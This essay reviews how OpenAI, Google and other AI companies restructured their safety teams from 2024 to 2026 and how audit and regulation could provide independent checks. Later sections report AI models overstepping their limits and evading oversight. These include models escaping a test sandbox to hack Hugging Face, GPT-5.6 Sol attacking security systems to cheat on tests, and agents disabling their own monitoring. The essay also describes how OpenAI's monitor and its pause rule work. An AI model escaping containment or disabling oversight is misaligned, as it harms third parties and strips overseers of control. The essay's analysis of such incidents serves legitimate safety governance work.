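In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor its 20% commitment and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. OpenAI replied that it had always intended the promise to cover safety work throughout the company. Altman likewise described it as a commitment to "safety efforts across the entire company" in a post that NDTV reproduced. This reading makes the promise much harder to check, because outsiders don't know what counts as a safety effort. Routine tests of a new chatbot might count toward the 20% even if nobody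 was studying how to control a superintelligent system.

The refused requests are stronger evidence than the percentage because they show that the team wanted to do more and could not. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. Five of them agreed with Leike that the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. According to the sources, Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to argue successfully for compute. The team therefore had little independence, since it could lose its compute if he fell out with Altman.

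### OpenAI's AGI Readiness team

In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes the company's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most ...". The team studied how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for such systems. Its head, Miles Brundage, advised OpenAI's executives and board, and concluded that neither the company nor any other leading AI developer was ready.

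Brundage announced the team's closure and his own resignation in the same post, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. He said he was leaving because he wanted more freedom to publish, wanted to be less biased about the industry, and had already told the executives and the board much of what he thought OpenAI needed to do. He did not accuse the company of abandoning safety, and he encouraged people to work there. His reasons don't explain why OpenAI didn't appoint another head. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision to pursue policy research elsewhere, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW.

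The team's economic researchers moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other members went to various teams. Brundage worked to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team a colleague was building. This handover was more orderly than Superalignment's because at least some of the projects had a named destination.

An organization can offer every member of a disbanded team another job and still lose the team's work if none of the new jobs includes it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a disbanded OpenAI team, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, members could look for other jobs within OpenAI, but Campbell left because she saw no opportunity there to focus on the work she wanted to do.

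### Research teams and review teams

A research team develops methods, such as a way to detect whether a model is hiding its intentions. A review team checks a particular release and decides or advises whether it should go ahead. A company that closes a research team loses a research agenda, and the effects may not appear for years. Without a review team's check, the next release may go out with a fault that the team would have caught.

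OpenAI's Superalignment research team was still operating when the company unveiled its GPT-4o model in May 2024, after giving staff only nine days to test the model's safety, according to Fortune (2024). So keeping the team would not necessarily have made later tests longer.

The other teams are harder to classify. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team mainly helped designers, although its memo on the image tool was a review. Brundage's teams did research and gave advice, but they also started OpenAI's program in which outside experts try to make its models misbehave, and they led the work on the company's first system cards, which describe a model's risks and test results. Meta's Responsible AI team had the broad task of preventing harm from the company's AI.

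None of the four teams is known to have had the authority to stop a release. Microsoft's researchers could not require the company to block artists' names, and Brundage's role was to advise. Superalignment came closest to having its own budget, but its managers controlled the compute it needed. At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI owned the general principles, while the Ethics and Society team wrote more specific rules where none existed. Brundage's teams shaped OpenAI's practices for releasing models, but that does not mean only they could waive a requirement.

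OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board reviewed models before release. Campbell testified that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in the same lawsuit that Altman had falsely told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Musk owns a competing AI company and had an interest in bringing out such testimony, but both women were describing events from their own time at OpenAI. If their accounts are right, people could bypass the company's formal review while its research teams were still intact.

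In late May 2024 OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board. The committee initially consisted of Altman and three other directors, half of the eight-person board, according to The Information. As chief executive, Altman was not independent of the safety decisions he was helping to review. In September OpenAI announced that he was no longer a member and that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, would lead the committee.

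### The case for a company-wide approach

Some AI safety experts shared Dean Ball's concern about an "us vs. them" divide. They told The Information that separating Superalignment from OpenAI's other researchers might have been a mistake from the start.

Ball added in the comments at Hyperdimensional that Superalignment's members seemed to think all of OpenAI was accountable to them. If he was right, they were acting like a review team without a review team's powers, which would have caused resentment and stopped very little. He also pointed out that several leading AI companies had made similar changes, which he said might mean there was a good reason for them. But the companies were all racing to release products, and that pressure could have led them to make the same mistake.

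He cited Anthropic, whose safety work he admired, as a company that had adopted the company-wide approach. Another reader had already noted that Anthropic also had a separate team studying how its models work internally, so Anthropic is evidence for combining that approach with a dedicated research team.

Critics also questioned whether integration was OpenAI's real motive. One reader argued that the company closed Superalignment because its leaders had resigned in protest. The order of events fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Ball replied that Leike was not a reliable witness because he had just lost an internal power struggle. Leike did have a grievance, but other people familiar with the team confirmed his complaint about compute.

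Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, went further than Leike in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024). He argued that Sutskever and Leike were not simply defending an obsolete department, since they could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable. If they sincerely believed AI was dangerous, he thought, they would not have left unless OpenAI had clearly given up on safety. He considered closing the team after ten months irresponsible, even if opinions inside the company had changed.

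Salib's first point is persuasive, but he omits other reasons researchers might quit. A researcher who has lost a dispute with management may expect to do better safety work at another company, even if her old employer still cares about the problem. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who led its alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. Salib's criticism of the timing is harder to answer. OpenAI had said in July 2023 that nobody knew how to control a superintelligent system, and it had not solved that problem by May 2024.

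### What happened to the work

OpenAI lost many of the people who could have continued Superalignment's research. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight safety researchers who had left, including Schulman. By then, about half of the company's safety staff had left within a few months, Fortune reported that October. Some of them joined competitors, so the field lost less than OpenAI did.

OpenAI also had trouble keeping track of its commitments. A former employee told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". By April 2025 the company had put its safety governance under a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group, whose full membership it did not publish.

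Research on controlling AI models continued at OpenAI, however. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three researchers whom the company fired in October 2026, described their work there in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They had tested whether models behave as intended, researched how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and worked on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They wrote that until their dismissal employees could raise concerns and disagree openly. Their account is good evidence against the claim that OpenAI stopped caring about safety in 2024, because they had little reason to flatter the company. OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

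The letter doesn't show whether OpenAI gave this research as much compute or as many people as it had promised Superalignment. Some of the work was also different, since the three researchers studied existing models. The work had also become more urgent. In 2024 Ball had asked for "a single example, anywhere on earth" of a model behaving in the ways that people worried about catastrophic risk had predicted. Two of the three researchers later helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Ball has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, as he announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

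## Rules and proposals for independent checks inside AI companies, 2022 to 2026

An AI company that spreads its safety researchers across research and product teams still needs somebody outside those teams to check the work. It could give that job to an executive who runs neither research nor products, to auditors who report to the board, or to people outside the company. Many banks use all three, and Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has proposed that AI companies do the same.

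### Three lines of defense

Banks use a scheme called the three lines of defense. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how it might work at a company such as OpenAI or DeepMind.

The first line is the line organization, where research leads and product managers build the models and manage the risks they create. Responsibility rises through the hierarchy to an executive such as the chief technology officer. Schuett advises against splitting this responsibility between two executives, because that can dilute it. The second line consists of risk managers under a chief risk officer, who help the developers but also monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which assesses how the first two lines manage risk and reports to the board of directors.

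Suppose a research lead tests whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon and concludes that it can't. A risk manager would ask whether the test was hard enough. An auditor would check whether the risk managers had ever rejected such a conclusion, and would tell the board how far to trust the risk managers' judgment. The research lead would remain responsible for the danger, as advocates of integration want.

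Schuett thought companies should "arguably" not give the risk managers' job to their existing technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. On this view, OpenAI's Superalignment team was never part of the second line of defense.

He also advised large technology companies to expand their existing risk and audit teams, since a new team just for AI risk could diffuse responsibility. But those teams mostly dealt with dangers to the company, such as lawsuits, and would have to learn about dangers to everyone else. Smaller AI labs usually had neither kind of team.

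### Criticism after the banking crisis

A British financial regulator had described the scheme by 2003. The scheme did not prevent the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which widespread failures of risk management helped cause. After the crisis, regulators began recommending the scheme, and it became much more popular.

Schuett summarizes four weaknesses that Arndorfer and Minto identified in the three lines of defense model in 2015. The people taking the risks had more reason to make profits than to be careful. Risk managers worked too closely with them and picked up their attitudes. The risk managers also often lacked the skill to challenge what they saw, and the value of an audit depended on what the individual auditor knew. Arndorfer and Minto proposed adding outside auditors and government supervisors as a fourth line.

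Other critics thought the scheme was bureaucratic and gave a false sense of security, because "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Risk managers may also not realize that they see only what the business chooses to show them. NASA's safety staff were at a similar disadvantage before the loss of Columbia.

Schuett does not think these problems discredit the scheme, but he found no high-quality study showing that it reduces risk. The surveys he cites mainly measure its popularity. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the scheme said their organization followed it. In 2021, 88% of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said the same.

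The evidence for internal audit alone is slightly better. In a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, researchers found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. But the researchers measured perceptions, and auditors often start with the riskiest units, which have the most room to improve.

Randomized trials on how companies organize themselves are sometimes possible, as the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat shows. Schuett is therefore too pessimistic in suggesting that the evidence is poor partly because nobody can run them. However, there are far fewer leading AI developers than plants in Gujarat, so a similar trial could detect only a very large effect.

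### The case for internal audit

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that internal auditors would help outside directors, who work part-time and depend on executives for information. The chief risk officer can tell these directors how dangerous a model is, and the head of internal audit can tell them whether that assessment is reliable.

The people who develop a model often also test it, and they may play down a worrying result because they want to release the model. Schuett suggests that auditors sit in on discussions of the results, examine how the company decides which tests to run, and check whether it follows its own safety policies. Employees who are afraid to raise a concern with their managers could take it to the auditors.

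Schuett's example of a badly informed board is OpenAI's in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman after directors reportedly felt he had withheld important information. Schuett admits it is hard to say what internal audit would have changed. Better information might have helped the directors make their case, but an auditor could not have enforced their decision. Altman was soon back, and several of them had to resign.

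He concedes three general weaknesses:

- Audits cause friction and delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing its GPT-4 model, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that took further weeks or months to fix.
- Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, so companies need outside auditors too.
- Few people know both AI and auditing, and the profession had not yet developed methods for auditing the most advanced AI models.

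In his earlier article he also acknowledged a complaint from other industries that internal auditors step in too late and side with management.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three things auditors can examine: a model's behavior; the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring; and the company's governance, including who approves a release and who can override a safeguard. Audits of a model give the most direct evidence about its dangers, but they are expensive, slow down releases and go out of date quickly. Gomez and colleagues consider governance audits cheaper and longer-lasting because governance seldom changes, though OpenAI's changes to its safety teams and board committee in 2024 suggest that it can change more often than they assume.

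The leading AI companies have released a major model roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. A company on that schedule would release about three between annual audits. An auditor could easily check whether each model had gone through the required review and discover a bypass like the one Rosie Campbell described in the Musk lawsuit, but customers would already be using the model by then. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest auditing different things at different intervals. They also see advantages in an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists, because an insider can examine secrets that the company would not show to outsiders.

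As of December 2025, they found little evidence that anyone was checking how AI companies were governed or whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Outside organizations such as METR and Apollo Research tested particular models for dangerous capabilities or deception, and security certifications covered some of the companies' systems.

### Decisions under the companies' safety frameworks

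An AI developer's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published one by 2024, when Schuett updated his article on internal audit. All three promised to pause development and deployment if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. But a pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved had a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards were good enough.

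The three companies ran many of their own tests, and METR also evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies gave their boards and internal reviewers different roles:

| Company | Internal reviewers in 2024 | Role of the board or other overseers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, with members from several parts of the company | Board took part in certain decisions and could overrule management |
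| Anthropic | Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which tried to show how the company's safety methods could fail | Board approved changes to the framework; a separate trust could elect and remove some directors |
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council, mostly concerned with the company's ethical principles | Schuett describes no equivalent power |

OpenAI's board had the clearest power over individual decisions. Anthropic's stress-testing team had an unusually direct mandate to find fault with its colleagues' work, but testing a safety method is different from deciding whether to release a model. None of the three companies appeared to have a chief risk officer or an internal audit function, though Schuett had only public information and the companies may have used other names.

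### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary code, or they can show that they comply another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026.

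The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), asks companies to assign four responsibilities for what it calls systemic risk. The scheme closely resembles the three lines of defense, with the board above them:

| Responsibility | Who should have it | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or another suitable independent body | Belongs to the board's supervisory role, separate from executive management |
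| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them | None required |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer | Must not also be responsible for research or product development |
| Assurance | Someone such as a head of internal audit, or a relevant subcommittee | Reports to the board or another independent body |

A company that follows this arrangement, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly. The rules are looser for smaller companies, which can, for instance, put a single director in charge of oversight.

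A company without a dedicated safety team could probably comply, because the Code assigns duties to people and does not require a department. It could put all its safety researchers in product teams, appoint a vice president to monitor risk, and arrange audits. But the vice president would be responsible for risk assessments, and the company would have to give her suitable staff, money, information and computing power. If she had to borrow testers from the teams she was checking, the company would have trouble showing that it had met this requirement.

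A company could not qualify for the presumption just by announcing that safety is everyone's job. It would still need a senior person outside research and product development to monitor the risk. A head of research could be responsible for the risk, as long as another executive monitored it.

The Code's requirement for computing power is welcome after Superalignment's experience, but it sets no minimum. The requirement also covers people who manage the risks of the company's models, so it might not help researchers studying systems that do not exist yet.

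The independence requirement is strongest at the top of the company. For staff who assess risks, the Code mentions "sufficient independence" only as one possible sign of a healthy risk culture, so a product manager could still write the performance review of a safety researcher on her team. The section on responsibilities does not give the monitoring executive authority to stop a release or sole authority to waive a safety requirement. NASA's technical authorities had more power over waivers.

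Outside evaluators provide some protection. If none took part in testing a model, the company must justify this in a report to the EU's AI Office.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly affects companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe their approach to "internal governance practices" for carrying it out. The law doesn't require a safety team, a chief risk officer or reviewers independent of product managers.

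The California law makes companies' own promises enforceable. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered, but the publicity might hurt more. If a framework promises that an independent group will review every model, a company that abolishes the group would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, assuming the change counts as material. A company whose framework never mentioned such a group would have nothing to announce, so the law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

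SB 53 also gives extra protection against retaliation to employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must let these employees report serious dangers anonymously, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report does not receive it. A safety engineer on a product team can therefore warn the board without going through her manager.

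A reorganization could change who has this protection. A researcher who moves to a product team and no longer assesses risks might lose it, although California's general whistleblower law would still apply to her. But if a company makes every employee responsible for safety, they might all be able to argue that they are covered.

According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

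New York weakened its RAISE Act in a similar way. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original required companies to designate senior compliance personnel. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, replaces this with a framework like California's. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, as published by Public.law, companies must describe their governance practices "in detail" but can still choose who does the checking. New York also left out California's whistleblower protections.

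In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that from 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The auditor must also assess the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for carrying out the framework. To assess empowerment, an auditor could ask whether the head of safety has ever delayed a release against a product manager's wishes.

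In Illinois, the company will hire its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat originally did. The state has rules to protect the auditor's independence, but DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly lets a state agency see the unredacted report. A draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee auditors, though companies would still hire them. Neither the Illinois rules nor the federal bill includes the central features of the Gujarat reform, which were random assignment of auditors and payment from a common pool.

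## OpenAI and Google reorganize safety work in 2026

When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he tried to hand some of his projects to its Mission Alignment team. In February 2026, OpenAI closed that team too. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes the company's description of the team's task as ensuring that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". OpenAI gave the members other roles and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist.

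OpenAI made a larger change in July 2026, when Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the job and that Saachi Jain would replace him on an interim basis. Heidecke's work had covered both training models to behave as intended and testing them for dangerous capabilities. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research lead, so the safety teams had not been very independent before July either.

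An executive who runs both research and safety can change a training plan as soon as her safety staff find a problem with it. She also has to judge whether her own research is safe enough to continue. Going by her title, Glaese could not be the separate risk executive that the EU's Code of Practice calls for, and OpenAI would need someone else in that role to benefit from the Code's presumption.

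### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over its responsibilities, with different people in charge of biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. Constantin objected that "no single team now holds the whole picture".

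OpenAI denied the report on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. The company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research) all reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". Engadget, which had repeated the newspaper's account, corrected its story and apologized. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reports that the only change to the team is that Dylan Scandinaro no longer heads it. Constantin's outlet put the denial at the top of her article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

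Both accounts describe senior staff dividing the safety work by subject, and neither describes OpenAI abandoning it. They differ on whether those staff still form a team and whether anything changed besides the team's leadership.

A statement from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, makes the denial harder to interpret. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes him as promising that the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development." That would be an odd thing to say if the only change was that one manager left his post. But Brockman may have been talking about the July merger of safety and research, in which case his statement is compatible with the denial.

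Having somebody responsible for comparing and combining the different risks matters more for safety than keeping a named team. Suppose the cybersecurity lead finds that a model can sometimes break out of a test environment, and the self-improvement lead finds that it can run training experiments without help. Each result might be tolerable alone, but together they mean that the model might escape and then work on improved versions of itself. A specialist in either subject could miss that.

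NASA had this problem when foam from one office's hardware damaged another's. OpenAI is better placed than the Shuttle program was, because its three leads share a boss. OpenAI has also said that its cross-company Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on models' capabilities. But the spokesperson's statement did not name a successor to Scandinaro. If the leads now report directly to Jain, then Jain has taken over the job of comparing catastrophic risks, probably along with most of Heidecke's other duties.

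### Why OpenAI says it integrated safety

Brockman gave a fuller explanation in September, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said Astra, OpenAI's newest model, was so capable that alignment and safety had become "even more front and center in terms of everyone's work". He described a cultural and operational change in which teams had to work together "very tightly in a loop", with much higher standards for how the company set its policies.

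This is the weak claim that everyone has safety duties. Brockman said OpenAI had acted on it by assigning 25% of its production engineers to secure its own systems. The engineers used Astra to look for weaknesses and help repair them.

Integration also gave one safeguard a more reliable supply of computing power than the Superalignment team had. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an automated system that watches models for signs of unauthorized behavior during training and testing. It adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. A monitor that the company requires for every run gets computing power whenever the run does. Managers could still drop the requirement, but they would have to tell the engineers to switch the monitor off.

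The Financial Times gave a less flattering account, summarized by Engadget, in which OpenAI called the change part of a "streamlining process" before going public. Sam Altman had asked employees to give up "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. According to CTech, one source told the newspaper there was "a bubbling sense of anxiety that they're not focused enough on the ...".

A company can want both to streamline and to integrate, but the two aims should have different results. If OpenAI mainly wanted to integrate, about as many people should be assessing catastrophic risks as before, but in different parts of the company. If it mainly wanted to streamline, fewer people should be doing this work, or they should have less time for it. Comparing the staff hours spent on it before and after July would help show which aim mattered more.

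Brockman also said that safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". Managers tend to give a bottleneck more people and money, which helps the safety staff. But they also look for ways to get work through it faster, so it matters whether the safety staff can refuse.

### Google moves its staff away from the models

In August 2026, Google made nearly the opposite change, moving an AI responsibility unit of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind, which builds its Gemini models, and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The unit tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies chatbots' psychological effects on users. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) takes these details from the Wall Street Journal, which reviewed the internal email announcing the move.

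Staff told their managers they would be less independent and see less of what the Gemini teams were building, and some asked to move to research groups instead. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises the fear that the unit would become worse at detecting threats.

Google had argued for integration only two years earlier. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the responsible AI teams in Google Research into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He told employees in *Building for our AI future* that this and related moves would create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level". If being close to the models improved the teams' work in 2024, Google needed a good reason to give up that advantage in 2026, when the models were far more capable.

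Google had moved safety staff into global affairs before. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that early in 2024 the company split a responsible innovation team of about 30 people and moved 90% of them to trust and safety, which is also part of global affairs. In his 2024 note, Pichai also mentions moving some responsibility teams to trust and safety. Google has therefore moved some safety staff closer to the model builders and others further away, sometimes within a few months.

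The 2026 move makes the unit more independent on the organization chart, because its testers no longer work for the division whose models they test. The head of global affairs is also not responsible for research or products, so Google's arrangement would meet that condition of the EU Code more easily than OpenAI's. But the testers now share a boss with Google's lobbyists, and a lobbyist who is telling legislators that Google's models are safe will not welcome a test result that suggests otherwise.

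Losing access to the design could do more damage than reporting to a new boss. In the earlier example, a builder misses 100 of a design's 1,000 flaws. An independent checker who misses 20% of those leaves 20, but one who can no longer see much of the design and misses 60% leaves 60. An embedded checker who shares some of the builder's blind spots leaves 37. A company with these numbers would therefore do better to bring the checker back inside the team if the outside checker misses more than 37%.

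Google could avoid most of this loss by guaranteeing the unit early access to unreleased models and a place in the Gemini teams' meetings. Woods warned that a separate safety group is easy to exclude, so Google would need to make the guarantee a formal rule.

### How the Hugging Face hack happened

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a controlled environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The accident happened during ExploitGym, a test of how well models can turn security flaws into working attacks. Tests of this kind are supposed to warn OpenAI of danger.

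Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had run the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and that the AI had done "very creative things" to get out. The interviewer replied that OpenAI had evidently not tested the sandbox well enough, and asked why it had not attacked its own defenses months earlier. Brockman answered that earlier models would have found much less. He said OpenAI had built a highly secure sandbox in early 2026 because it expected models with strong hacking skills, but did not say whether the ExploitGym test used that sandbox.

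OpenAI's experiment did not go through the safeguards that the company applied to customers' requests at the time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says, based on tests the company ran afterwards, that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. The company's monitoring of internal work had focused on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

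Hazards like this are the best argument for Brockman's tight loop, because they are easy to miss when research, security and product teams each protect their own area. Someone who knew both the product safeguards and the research environment might have asked why the more dangerous activity had less protection. But a dedicated team responsible for the whole company could have asked the same question. OpenAI had such a team for catastrophic risks, with its own head, when the hack happened, and either nobody asked the question or nobody acted on the answer.

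### What OpenAI paused in August

On August 7, about a week after the reported breakup of the Preparedness team, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" hacking abilities. A model reaches that level under OpenAI's safety framework if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before and was pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms that the framework required the slowdown and says it may have been the first commitment of its kind by a leading AI developer.

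OpenAI responded that summer by stopping several kinds of work for different reasons, though news reports often treat this as a single pause. Two of the entries below involve reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| What OpenAI paused | Reason it gave | When work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | Hugging Face hack | Case by case |
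| Astra work that did not meet the new security rules | Possible Critical hacking ability | As each activity met the rules |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Time to secure research systems and extend monitoring | After two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Need for stronger safeguards and more evidence that models behave as intended | August 28 |

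The framework accounts for the Astra restrictions, but its part in the other pauses is less clear. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) links the two-week pause to OpenAI's promise in the framework to stop development at the Critical level, and says the company had never before paused development for safety reasons. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but two weeks later it wrote that it had paused training after the hack to harden its systems. It also wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", so it seems to have held back the largest run partly on its executives' judgment.

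The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI could still detect a dangerous capability and act on it after the July changes. The evaluators got an unwelcome result about an important product, and the result reached people with the power to stop work, who stopped some of it at what OpenAI called "great cost". But the evaluators may have been using tests that the Preparedness team designed before July. If so, the pauses do not show that OpenAI can design new tests under the new arrangement.

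They are weaker evidence of independence. OpenAI had just attacked another company by accident, and reporters and the White House were watching, so its executives had their own reasons to be careful. Nothing in OpenAI's posts suggests that a safety manager had to overrule anyone. The company then decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough to restart the largest run and release Astra, though it had said that government agencies and outside safety organizations would also test the model. It also announced that it would revise the framework. Stop authority is easiest to use when senior managers already want to stop, so a launch that they wanted and the head of safety opposed would be a harder test.

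If the new monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The researchers therefore have to show that the run is safe to continue, whereas during the Space Shuttle Columbia's last flight, engineers had to show that the wing was in danger.

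The rule could let an agent go on working for up to an hour, because OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. The company also makes three teams responsible for stopping the agent, and if each team waits for another to act, they will repeat the mistake of Deming's five inspectors. OpenAI could fix this by naming one person on duty who must stop the run unless all three teams agree that the alarm is false.

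The safety work on Astra supports the case for integration. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face hack that gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests when it ran without the usual product safeguards. Astra never did. If OpenAI ran 100 tests, Astra's true rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that would be a very large improvement. OpenAI credits changes at several stages of training, which safety researchers can hardly make without working closely with the people who train the models. It also describes this work as long-running, so most of it must have begun before July.

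### Why the timing proves little

OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face before the end of July, so the reported breakup of the company's Preparedness team, which came later, cannot have caused the hack.

The hack was one of many incidents. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) refers to a run of disclosures about OpenAI's agents acting without authorization. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Most therefore came between the end of Mission Alignment in February and Chen's memo in July. On October 20 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

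When a company has frequent incidents and frequent reorganizations, some of them will fall close together by chance, so timing alone does not show that the February closure caused the May and June cases or that the July changes caused the later ones. Suppose a company averages one serious incident a month, whatever its structure. The probability of at least one in the month after any given reorganization is 1 − *e*⁻¹, or about 63%. With three reorganizations at least a month apart, the probability that at least one is followed by an incident within a month is about 95%.

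More capable models could also explain both the incidents and the reorganizations, because they are better at breaking out of a sandbox and give a company a reason to change how it organizes safety. CTech mentions reports of similar behavior by models from Anthropic and Meta, companies organized differently from OpenAI. This suggests that the spread of capable agents accounts for at least some of the problem.

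The incident counts after August will be especially hard to interpret because OpenAI extended its monitoring. A company that goes from monitoring half of its agents' activity to monitoring all of it will record about twice as many incidents even if the agents behave as before. A rise could mean that the new arrangement is working better. The rate of incidents per monitored hour, for models of similar ability, would be much more informative than the total.

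OpenAI's critics can use these objections too. If a rise in incidents after July would not show that integration failed, an autumn with few incidents would not have shown that it succeeded. NASA's managers made the mistake of treating several years of successful flights as evidence that they could safely cut inspections.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained his reasons in The Atlantic on October 3. In three and a half years there, he led the drafting of the current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush between launches left too little room for care. He wanted AI developers to work with the rigor of a nuclear plant.

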